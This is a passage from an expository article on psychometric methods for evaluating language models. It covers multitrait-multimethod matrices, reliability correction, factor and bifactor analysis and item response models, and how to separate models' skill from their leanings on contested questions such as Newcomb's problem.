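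In the other failure, those five cells return to their original values, and all nine correlations between skill and leaning are higher. The three within a method exceed 0.60, and the six across methods range from 0.50 to 0.58. The validity values are unchanged and still look respectable on their own. But the multiple-choice leaning score now correlates more strongly with free-text skill (0.58) than with free-text leaning (0.56). The second criterion fails, and the evaluator has no evidence that the leaning tests measure anything besides skill.

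A test of social intelligence failed in this way. Campbell and Fiske rearranged data that R. L. Thorndike had published in 1936, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary subtests as three methods. The social intelligence subtests had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with mental alertness subtests that used a different method. High social intelligence scores seemed to reflect general mental ability.

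Another of their examples pairs a competence with a disposition. Mayo had measured the intelligence and effort of 166 people, using both peer ratings and objective measures. The two traits correlated at 0.66 when peers rated them, but at only 0.10 when measured objectively. Objectively measured effort even correlated more closely with rated intelligence (0.46) than with rated effort (0.40). The likely cause is a halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression of a person and let it influence every rating. Graders who mark a model's essay for both skill and stance could make the same mistake, so the worked example uses separate groups.

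Most of the human studies that Campbell and Fiske collected did badly, with method variance usually exceeding trait variance. They thought research on individual differences typically failed the third criterion. A matrix of AI scores that fails it is therefore not unusual, but its scores still reflect the form of the tests more than the traits.

### Why a low correlation can mislead

Noise in two tests lowers the correlation between them. If each has a reliability of 0.5, half the variation in its scores is noise, and even two tests of exactly the same trait would correlate at only about 0.5. The standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the highest one that the reliabilities allow:

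corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose a test of skill and a test of leaning correlate at 0.40, and each has a reliability of 0.5. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.80. Models' true standing on one trait would therefore largely predict their standing on the other, though an evaluator who saw only the 0.40 might call the traits distinct. If both reliabilities were 0.9, the corrected correlation would be only 0.44.

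The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates used in it. If the true reliabilities were 0.7 and the evaluator estimated them at 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.80 when it should be 0.57. In small samples, the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

A narrow sample also lowers correlations. If an evaluator tests only the strongest current models, their skill scores will hardly differ, and skill will correlate weakly with everything. Campbell and Fiske considered a sample especially hazardous when it is narrower on one trait than on another. AI evaluators could easily get such a sample if they test models that have similar skill but very different leanings.

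The observed correlation can also be zero because two influences cancel out. For example, more skilled models might lean slightly away from one-boxing, while the tests' shared format pushes both scores in the same direction.

A matrix can pass every criterion even when skill affects the leaning scores. By the misunderstanding formula, confusion can pull the weaker models' leaning scores toward the middle. If the models lean in opposite directions, this can happen without making skill and leaning correlate. If each model also misunderstands about as much under all three methods, its leaning scores will agree across methods. The matrix would then pass, but the evaluator would still underestimate how strongly the weaker models lean.

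High correlations can mislead too, because distinct traits can go together, as height and weight do. Campbell and Fiske expected assertiveness and talkativeness to correlate but still thought psychologists should be able to tell them apart. Among AI models, skill and a leaning could rise together because understanding the arguments leads to a particular view, or because the developers of the most capable models also happen to train them toward that view. The second failing matrix is compatible with both explanations, and also with there being only one trait. To tell these possibilities apart, the evaluator would need models that combine high skill with the opposite leaning.

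### Later statistical versions

Campbell and Fiske judged their matrices mostly by eye. Later researchers replaced this with confirmatory factor models, in which each score is a weighted sum of a trait, a method and an error:

score = a × trait + b × method + error

The evaluator decides in advance which trait and method each score depends on, and software estimates the weights for all the scores together. In exploratory factor analysis, by contrast, the software finds the grouping. Suppose one skill score has an estimated trait weight of a = 0.8 and an estimated method weight of b = 0.4. If all the variables are standardised and the trait, method and error are uncorrelated, the trait accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the score and the method for 0.4² = 16%.

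Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe the version of these models with correlated traits and correlated methods as the conceptual gold standard. But software often fails to find a solution for it, or returns impossible results such as negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable because they restrict the method factors, but experts disagree on which to use. Marsh and colleagues instead measure each combination of trait and method with several items, estimate correlations free of measurement error, and use these to formally test the original criteria.

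They demonstrate this on 18,047 students, using achievement, interest, enjoyment, self-concept and task value as the traits and five school subjects, such as physics and biology, in place of methods. The design compares a competence with several dispositions, as an evaluator of contested questions needs to do, but it does not vary the form of measurement. Achievement comes from test questions and interest from self-ratings in every subject, so part of the apparent separation between them could come from that difference in form. An AI evaluation would have the same problem if it measured every competence with an answer key and every disposition with a questionnaire.

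Sample size is a harder problem for AI. If two scores correlate at 0.50 across 25 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.75. With so few models, validity values of 0.50 would be very hard to distinguish from comparison values of 0.30, and fitting a confirmatory model with five or six factors would not be feasible.

Two simpler checks need only the correlations among questionnaire items and the factors behind them. One, the Fornell-Larcker criterion from 1981, starts with each item's loading, its correlation with the construct it is meant to measure. The average of the squared loadings, called the "average variance extracted", is the share of the items' variation that the construct accounts for. A construct passes if the square root of this average exceeds its correlation with every other construct. For example, three items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have an average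 variance extracted of about 0.50, and its square root is about 0.70. Their construct would count as distinct from another if the two correlated at 0.6, but not if they correlated at 0.75.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt proposed in 2015, compares correlations between traits with correlations within them. Its numerator is the average correlation between items of different traits. Its denominator is the geometric mean of the two average correlations within each trait. Researchers usually take a ratio above 0.85 or 0.90 as a warning that the traits are not distinct. In the worked example, with methods in place of items, the different-trait, different-method correlations average 0.113, and the validity values average 0.557 for skill and 0.513 for leaning:

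ratio = 0.113 / √(0.557 × 0.513) = 0.21

In the matrix where skill and leaning merge, an average of 0.53 in the numerator gives a ratio of 0.99. The ratio allows for unreliability because noise lowers both the numerator and the denominator.

Neither check replaces a second method of measurement. If every item is a rating on the same scale, the checks can show that a respondent treats two groups of questions differently, but not that either group measures anything beyond answers on that scale.

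### Personality questionnaires as two methods

Most applications of these tools to language models concern personality. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Both questionnaires cover the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They come from different research traditions, and one has 300 items while the other has 44. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

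A correlation needs variation, and one model answering one questionnaire provides almost none. The researchers created variation by putting each item into 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short self-descriptions (such as liking to remodel homes) with five instructions and five response scales. They then correlated the two questionnaires across the prompts, separately for each model. The correlations describe how one model's answers shift with the persona and wording, not how models differ from one another.

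Serapio-García and colleagues averaged the five validity values for each model. They also computed how far these exceeded the correlations between different traits on the two questionnaires, and took a margin of at least 0.40 as evidence of discriminant validity. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average validity value | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
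| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why convergence alone doesn't establish that traits are distinct. The two questionnaires agreed well on each trait, but a margin of 0.28 implies that different traits correlated at about 0.56 on average. A persona that raised one trait score tended to shift the others too.

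The two questionnaires are also similar methods, since both ask for self-ratings and used the same personas, instructions and response scales. A correlation of 0.90 between them is therefore closer to reliability than to validity on the continuum that Campbell and Fiske described. The margin by which it exceeds the correlations between different traits is more informative, because a general habit such as agreeing with everything would tend to raise those correlations too.

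None of the five traits is a competence or a stance on a contested question, but competence still affected the results. All the base models failed, larger instruction-tuned models generally did better than smaller ones, and the improvement tracked scores on reading and reasoning benchmarks. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind those scores also help a model portray a personality consistently. If so, a questionnaire can measure disposition only in a fairly capable model, and a weak model's flat profile may only mean that it could not follow the task.

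### Self-report and behaviour

A questionnaire can pass every internal check and still fail to predict what a model does. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with methods that differ far more from each other. Earlier studies had found that models' self-descriptions didn't match their conduct, but those studies used human personality traits, which may not describe how models differ. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about habits that language models are known for, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

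Answers to the 240 direct self-rating items yielded five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales were very reliable. Internal consistency was at least 0.93 on each, and the models' scores in one half of the runs correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores in the other half.

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 realistic requests and collected 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits, and three AI judges rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

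| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions barely correlated with either group's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

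Unreliable human ratings do not explain most of the gap. The models' average human ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so their correlations with self-report could have reached 0.55 to 0.78. After correction for unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits lay between −0.18 and 0.26. Guardedness is the clearest failure because it had the most reliable human ratings and the strongest agreement between people and judges. Of the three explanations for failed convergence, a fault in a single method fits this pattern best. Observers can see stable differences in caution that the questionnaire does not pick up.

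Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction, but the confidence interval for the uncorrected value runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with how many words a model wrote (0.12).

Responsiveness shows how two methods can seem independent when they are not. Self-report correlated with the AI judges' ratings at 0.53 but with human ratings at only 0.18. If one underlying trait explained all three measures, self-report should correlate with the human ratings at 0.53 × 0.59 (about 0.3) or higher. The shortfall is within sampling error for 25 models, so Contreras treats it as only suggestive. Still, language models wrote both the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings, and they may share an idea of what a good assistant is like. An evaluator who fills a matrix with AI-graded essays and AI self-reports could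 mistake shared method variance for convergent validity.

Even the results from two forms of self-report did not agree. Sixty of the 300 items described a situation and asked which of four responses the model would give. Across models, scores on these items had an average correlation of −0.07 with direct self-ratings for the same habits. This could mean that self-report itself fails or that models answer differently whenever the format changes.

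Contreras also compared the five traits with the Big Five and called the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The largest correlation was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, and none of the 25 was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the two questionnaires measure different traits by the same method, so the matrix has no validity values, which are the central part of the original design. The comparison of self-reports, human ratings and judges' ratings is much closer to the design Campbell and Fiske intended.

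The questionnaire recorded only how models described themselves, so none of the five traits was a measured competence, not even Responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and structuring an answer well. No scale measured a stance on a contested question either. A statement such as "I would take only the opaque box" is more specific than a claim about general habits and might predict behaviour better. But until someone checks, an evaluator has little reason to assume that a model's stated choice in Newcomb's problem predicts what it would do as an agent facing an accurate predictor.

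### Matrices that leave out part of the design

*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fornell-Larcker criterion in a study of attitudes to online shopping. The researchers gave 13 items about Amazon's product recommendations to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, 500 times each, and to 248 people. The items cover three constructs: how useful the recommendations seem, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. To vary the models' answers, the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question, and the model answered the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in view.

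All four models met the criterion. For GPT-4o, the correlations between the three constructs were 0.53 to 0.62, while the square roots of the average variance extracted were higher, at 0.88 to 0.93. These correlations mostly reflect how a model continues from a random start, so they are better evidence that it can keep its answers coherent than evidence that it has attitudes to shopping.

Llama 2 also passed, but its result shows the danger of noisy scales. Its usefulness and purchase-intention scores correlated at 0.50, below the square roots of about 0.72 and 0.60 implied by the published figures. Yet Li and colleagues estimated the reliabilities of the two scales at only 0.77 and 0.41. Correcting the correlation for these reliabilities gives 0.50 / √(0.77 × 0.41), or about 0.89, so the two constructs may hardly be distinct in the model's answers. The paper interprets its results as evidence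 of "psychological reasoning", which would be a competence, but all three constructs in the matrix were attitudes or intentions, and none was a stance on a contested question.

Another approach is to validate the items on people first. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, had GPT-4o write five replies to each of 104 real requests for advice or help, which gave 520 replies. About 46 people rated how closely each reply matched their own thoughts and also completed standard questionnaires on values and personality. A reply counts toward a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's scores on that value. These correlations provide some convergent evidence that the items measure the intended values, which a researcher's label alone would not. Han and colleagues then used the items to compare the values of 44 models.

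The procedure is weaker on discriminant validity, because one reply can count toward several values. Campbell and Fiske criticised a personality inventory for sharing items between scales in the same way, because any error in a shared item raises the correlation between the scales. Chance is also a problem, since with 46 raters about 4% of correlations would be above 0.3 or below -0.3 even if the replies were unrelated to the traits. Han and colleagues checked 7,800 correlations and found 836 outside that range, about 300 of which could have arisen by chance alone. They measured values and personality but not competence.

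The most ambitious proposal is *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which represents each of a model's answers as a point in a space, such as a political map with an economic and a social axis, and uses distances in that space as measurements. Paraphrase instability, for example, is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded versions of a question and the centre of those answers. The paper groups nine such measures under three main traits: instability, position (where the answers are centred and how far they range) and coverage (whether they present both sides of a disputed question).

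The paper calls this a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but its cells contain the names of measures, whereas Campbell and Fiske's contained correlations. Adding data would not complete the test, because each method measures only one trait. Rewording is used only for instability, and two-sided prompts only for coverage. The matrix therefore has no cells for different traits measured by the same method. Coverage also has only one method, so its convergence across methods could not be tested. Some measures would also correlate by construction. For example, the score for divergence between languages is a ratio with paraphrase instability as its denominator, so noise in the instability measure also changes the divergence score.

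Sakhawat and colleagues include contested stances in their framework, since position covers a model's political views. But they exclude logic, arithmetic and computer code, because changing a single character can reverse the meaning of an answer. This rules out many of the questions with an answer key that an evaluator would use to measure competence. The framework therefore covers a model's leaning toward one-boxing, but not its skill at working out what each decision theory recommends.

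## What does factor analysis show about language models?

Evaluators use Campbell and Fiske's matrix to test a grouping they have already chosen. In factor analysis, researchers instead look for a small number of latent factors that could have produced the correlations between many tests. If reasoning tests and stance items shared a single factor, an evaluator would have no statistical reason to report skill and stance separately. Nearly all the research on language models uses tests with answer keys, and its main finding is that one factor accounts for most of the differences between models' scores.

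### Loadings, factors and error

The factor model extends the trait-and-method equation to any number of latent factors:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

Each language model has its own value on each factor, and each test has its own loadings. A loading is the correlation between a test's scores and a factor if the scores and factors are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated. The error term covers random noise and anything peculiar to one test, such as an awkward answer format. The equation for all the tests at once is x = Lf + e, where x holds the scores, L the loadings, f the factors and e the errors.

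These invented loadings show two results that an evaluator might get from three reasoning tests and three stance items:

| Test | One shared factor | Two factors: skill | Two factors: evidential leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Logic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| What each decision theory recommends | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Taking one box in Newcomb's problem | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
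| Taking one box in a medical version | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cooperating with a twin | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The correlation that a factor produces between two tests is the product of their loadings on it. With one shared factor, mathematics has a loading of 0.9 and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has a loading of 0.7. They correlate at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so a model's mathematics score is a good guide to its choice of boxes. With two factors, mathematics has loadings of 0.9 and 0.0, and one-boxing has loadings of 0.1 and 0.8. The products add up to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.0 × 0.8 = 0.09, so the mathematics score is almost no guide to the choice.

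The researcher names the factors and partly chooses the loadings too. Suppose the researcher replaces skill and leaning with two new factors, their sum and their difference, each divided by √2 to keep it standardised. Mathematics and one-boxing now both load at 0.64 on the sum, which looks like a general factor. On the difference, mathematics loads at 0.64 and one-boxing at −0.49. The implied correlation between the two tests is still 0.09, so the data give no reason to prefer either description. Researchers call this change of factors "rotation", and they usually pick the version in which each test loads strongly on as few factors as possible.

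An exploratory analysis estimates every loading, while in a confirmatory one the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance, such as the loading of mathematics on evidential leaning. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an early study of each kind. Burnell and colleagues (2023) explored the scores of 29 language models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. BBQ, a test of social bias, loaded on the reasoning factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) started from a theory of human intelligence that has separate factors for abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They could not get this structure to fit the scores of 591 language models acceptably. The structure that fit had a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading,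 writing and specialised knowledge.

### How much variance, and how many factors?

Many AI researchers use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. A principal component is a weighted sum of the test scores, and the first component uses the weights that capture the most variation between models. The method has no error term, so the components include noise and quirks of format.

This makes percentages from the two methods hard to compare. Suppose five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. A single factor with loadings of √0.5, or about 0.71, reproduces these correlations exactly. It accounts for 50% of the total variance and 100% of the shared variance, the part the factors explain. The first principal component of the same tests accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60% of the total variance.

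A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures, counted in tests. In the example, the component captures 60% of the variance of five tests, so its eigenvalue is 3. Under an old rule, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but factors in random data can also pass, because some unrelated scores will correlate by chance. With ten unrelated tests, the largest eigenvalue is typically above 2 if 20 models have taken them, and about 1.1 if 2,000 have. In parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, researchers generate many random datasets of the same size as the real one and compute their eigenvalues. They keep the largest factor if its eigenvalue exceeds the largest random one, then compare the second largest, and so on, until a real eigenvalue no longer exceeds its random counterpart.

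### Is the large factor a proxy for size?

Kearns applied these methods to 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models that closed in 2025. The scores came from 19 multiple-choice tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Parallel analysis supported five factors, but one accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. The next largest accounted for 16%.

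The large factor partly tracked the models' size, measured by their number of parameters. An S-shaped curve based on the logarithm of size predicted 47% of the variation in it. Kearns concluded that the factor was mainly a proxy for size, and built a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + residual

The task scores then depend on several such capabilities through loadings, as in ordinary factor analysis. Kearns also transformed the scores so that each task's accuracy could rise along an S-shaped curve from the level of random guessing toward 100%. These are the results with the transformed scores:

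| Index | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| CFI | higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | lower | 0.011 | 0.014 |

AIC and BIC are indices of parsimony. They improve when a statistical model makes the observed data more probable and worsen with each extra quantity it estimates. The other three indices measure absolute fit, such as how closely the statistical model's implied correlations match the observed ones. Including size clearly improved parsimony and slightly worsened absolute fit, although both versions fit acceptably by the usual standards.

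The gain in parsimony shows that size helps to predict scores, but not that the large factor was merely size, because a real ability that grows with size would produce the same gain. Kearns also points out that the structured version has no single dominant factor, since its three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But the version with transformed scores and no size variable gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation alone was enough to break up the large factor.

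Kearns then left out one task at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18 and used them to predict scores on the missing one. Kearns fitted the prediction formula to the lowest-scoring 80% of models, so it had to extrapolate to the rest. The structured version had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. It beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the total gain came from a single task about sequences of events. A more sensitive test, comparing the two methods task by task using the published errors, still gives a p-value of about 0.18.

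### Ability, scale or simultaneous improvement

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that variance was even more concentrated in one factor among 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76. Kearns's 72% is a percentage of the shared variance, not the total. The largest eigenvalue in Kearns's data was 11.7 out of 19, so even the first principal component captured only 62% of the total variance.

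Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their factor as "general capability", while Kearns regards such factors as proxies for scale. They disagree partly about what a factor is. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the observation that scores on different tests rise together from the claim that a single mechanism causes this. Nobody disputes that the scores rise together. Desai and colleagues sorted 17 capability benchmarks into four groups, such as reasoning and knowledge, and found that model rankings often correlated as strongly between groups as within them. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories.

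Such correlations can arise without a single ability. Among schoolchildren of mixed ages, arithmetic and vocabulary scores rise together because older children are better at both. The arithmetic test still measures a skill, but the correlation isn't evidence that arithmetic and vocabulary are the same skill. Language models of different sizes and release dates differ in a similar way. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a long period correlate more strongly because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

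Removing these influences shrinks the general factor but does not eliminate it. When Kearns subtracted the scores that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue from 11.7 to 9.3, so the factor is more than a proxy for parameter count. In Krakauer's study of 19 models on five benchmarks, release date alone predicted between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. When he removed a linear time trend, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. His sample is small, and neither adjustment is complete. For example, two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in their amount of training data.

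What remains could be one ability, or several abilities that developers improve together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, developers can raise only one underlying ability, and every score rises with it. In the contingent world, coding, mathematics and vision each need separate work. Developers do all of it because customers want all three, so benchmark scores look nearly the same as in the deep world.

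If performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one ability, a model's scores in mathematics and logic are a reasonable guide to how well it will analyse a contested question such as a moral dilemma. If developers build each skill separately, those scores are much weaker evidence of good moral reasoning, which few benchmarks reward.

### A component that separates developers

Epoch AI looked for evidence about the two worlds in the variance left over after the general component. Its analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark listed. A second component was borderline by parallel analysis. Its weights were positive for tests of computer use and office work as an agent, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

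Five of Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of this component, and five OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o, were at the other. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and took it as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without separate work. The evidence is weak partly because many models had not been tested on many of the benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from models with similar scores, which may exaggerate how alike related models are.

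Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so if all the weights of the first are positive, any later component must have weights of both signs. A negative weight on mathematics therefore means that Claude models did worse in mathematics than their general level would predict, though they may still have been good at it.

After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found negative correlations in seven of ten pairs, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted them as signs of specialisation beneath the general factor. But his first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so the five remainders for each model had to sum to nearly zero. Five remainders of equal variance that sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The general pattern of negative correlations is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though individual pairs may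 still be informative, such as the mathematics and science tests that remained positively correlated. An evaluator who removed a general component from a mixture of reasoning tests and stance items could likewise find a trade-off between skill and stance that the arithmetic had created.

### Separating stance from skill with a bifactor model

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains that in a standard bifactor model, every item loads on a general factor and on exactly one specific factor. The specific factor covers what a group of items has in common beyond the general factor.

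In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 language models from the leaderboard that Kearns used, this time with all six of its benchmarks. They preferred the bifactor model. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out answer, it assigned the higher probability of success to the correct one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model with a single general factor. The most flexible structure, which also let the specific factors correlate, matched the observed correlations best but scored only 77%, which suggests that it had fitted noise in the data.

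The general factor rose steeply with model size, and this relationship was very stable. The specific factor for IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, barely changed with size. A tenfold increase had an estimated effect of −0.08, while instruction tuning had an effect of 1.82. Following instructions is a skill, not a stance, but the result is encouraging because it shows that a bifactor model can separate something developers set through tuning from something that grows with scale.

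An evaluator could use the same structure for contested questions. Tests with answer keys would load only on the general factor, and stance items would load on both it and a leaning factor. For one-boxing, invented loadings might give:

rate of one-boxing = 0.3 × general capability + 0.7 × evidential leaning + error

All the variables here are standardised, so a rate of zero means an average rate. The evaluator would need at least three stance items, preferably in different formats, because with only two, the data could not determine both loadings on the leaning factor.

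The leaning factor in this equation captures only part of a model's leaning. The two factors are assumed to be uncorrelated, so any tendency of more capable models to take one box goes into the general factor. A model two standard deviations above average in capability and average on the leaning factor would take one box more often than average, by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations. An evaluator who reported only its leaning factor would call its view typical. The statistics also cannot show whether the 0.3 loading on the general factor comes from better understanding or from developers' training.

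The equation also adds the influence of skill to that of leaning, so it cannot correct for misunderstanding, which multiplies a leaning instead.

Good fit alone does not show that a leaning factor exists. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled items between benchmarks and refitted the flexible structures, the structures often still fit well. An evaluator should run the same check by mixing stance items with reasoning items, and trust the leaning factor only if the correct grouping fits clearly better than the shuffled ones.

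### Too few independent models

Factor analysis usually assumes that the test-takers are independent draws from a population, but language models are not. Many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so Hardy and colleagues warn of "pseudo-replication", in which copies make a result look more precise than it is. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text and often release only the models that do well in internal tests.

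Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models gave the same wrong answers to more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would make them agree a third of the time. Among 349 models tested on a different set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Adding strong models from new developers therefore adds less independent evidence than one might expect.

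A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent cases. If k cases have an average correlation of r, then:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula for effective sample size to nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. The same reasoning applies within each family of related models. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models from 50 unrelated families of 20, and stances within a family correlate at 0.5. For estimating an average stance, the sample is equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95 independent models.

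Researchers can allow for this when they calculate uncertainty. Desai and colleagues drew whole families at random instead of single models, which keeps a large family from counting as many separate pieces of evidence. But families can also create factors. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for items on which some families did unexpectedly well and checked whether the pattern reappeared among models from different owners. It did on all five benchmarks, with median correlations of 0.31 to 0.59. If a stance test had similar patterns, a factor analysis could find a "leaning" that only reflected which family each model came from.

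Most AI studies outside the large leaderboards are also very small. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, report that the coherence of a model's reasoning steps is distinct from its accuracy and consistency, because they found no significant correlation between coherence and either of the other two. Their 28 observations came from seven models, each tested on four datasets, and seven models are too few to rule out even a strong relationship.

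Stances are harder to study than skills because developers can choose them. Most developers want their models to be good at mathematics but succeed to different degrees, which gives researchers variation to analyse. A developer that wants its models to stay neutral on politics or to cooperate in games may give all of them nearly the same stance. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, for example, Anthropic's models had almost identical cooperation rates, so adding more of them to the sample would add almost no information about how cooperation relates to skill. The effective sample size for such a stance is closer to the number of developers, seven in that study, than to the number of models, and any factor that separates the developers could be mistaken for the stance.

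Evaluators could create the missing variation by taking several base models that differ in skill, fine-tuning one copy of each toward one-boxing and another toward two-boxing, and giving all the copies the same tests. The models' leanings would then vary independently of skill and developer. If the two copies of each base model still had different reasoning scores, either the tests gave higher scores for one conclusion or the fine-tuning changed how well the models reason.

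## Do skill and preference need different statistical models?

In the factor model, a score rises steadily with any factor that has a positive loading, whether the factor is a skill or a leaning. This assumption makes sense for skill, because a better mathematician should solve more problems, but it often fails for preferences, because people can reject a statement for going too far or for not going far enough. The difference is easier to see in item response models, which predict answers to single questions instead of total scores.

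### The ability curve

The standard two-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability along an S-shaped curve. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If a is 1, a test-taker whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance, and one two units below has a 12% chance. If a is 2, the chances are 98% and 2%. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every item.

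Software can estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. The ability estimate depends on which items a language model solves as well as how many. If two models each solve one of two items, the one that solved the more discriminating item gets the higher estimate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that an evaluator who uses this formula has adopted a particular theory of capability. The theory treats errors as random noise, although a change of wording can shift an AI system's answers systematically.

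The same kind of curve can describe stances if agreement takes the place of a correct answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) tried this with 105 statements about American social and economic politics. They fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of a small Llama model, then collected 105 open-ended replies to each statement from each of these four models and the two originals. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or a refusal. The researchers fitted one curve to whether a model refused and another to the positions it took when it answered, which keeps refusals from counting as moderate views. They report that the original models often avoided taking a position rather than showing a political leaning. The evidence is limited because all 630 replies per statement came from variants of two models.

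Because the curve for positions moves in only one direction, a more conservative model must agree more strongly with a conservative statement. That is reasonable for an extreme statement but not for a moderate one.

### Disagreeing from either side

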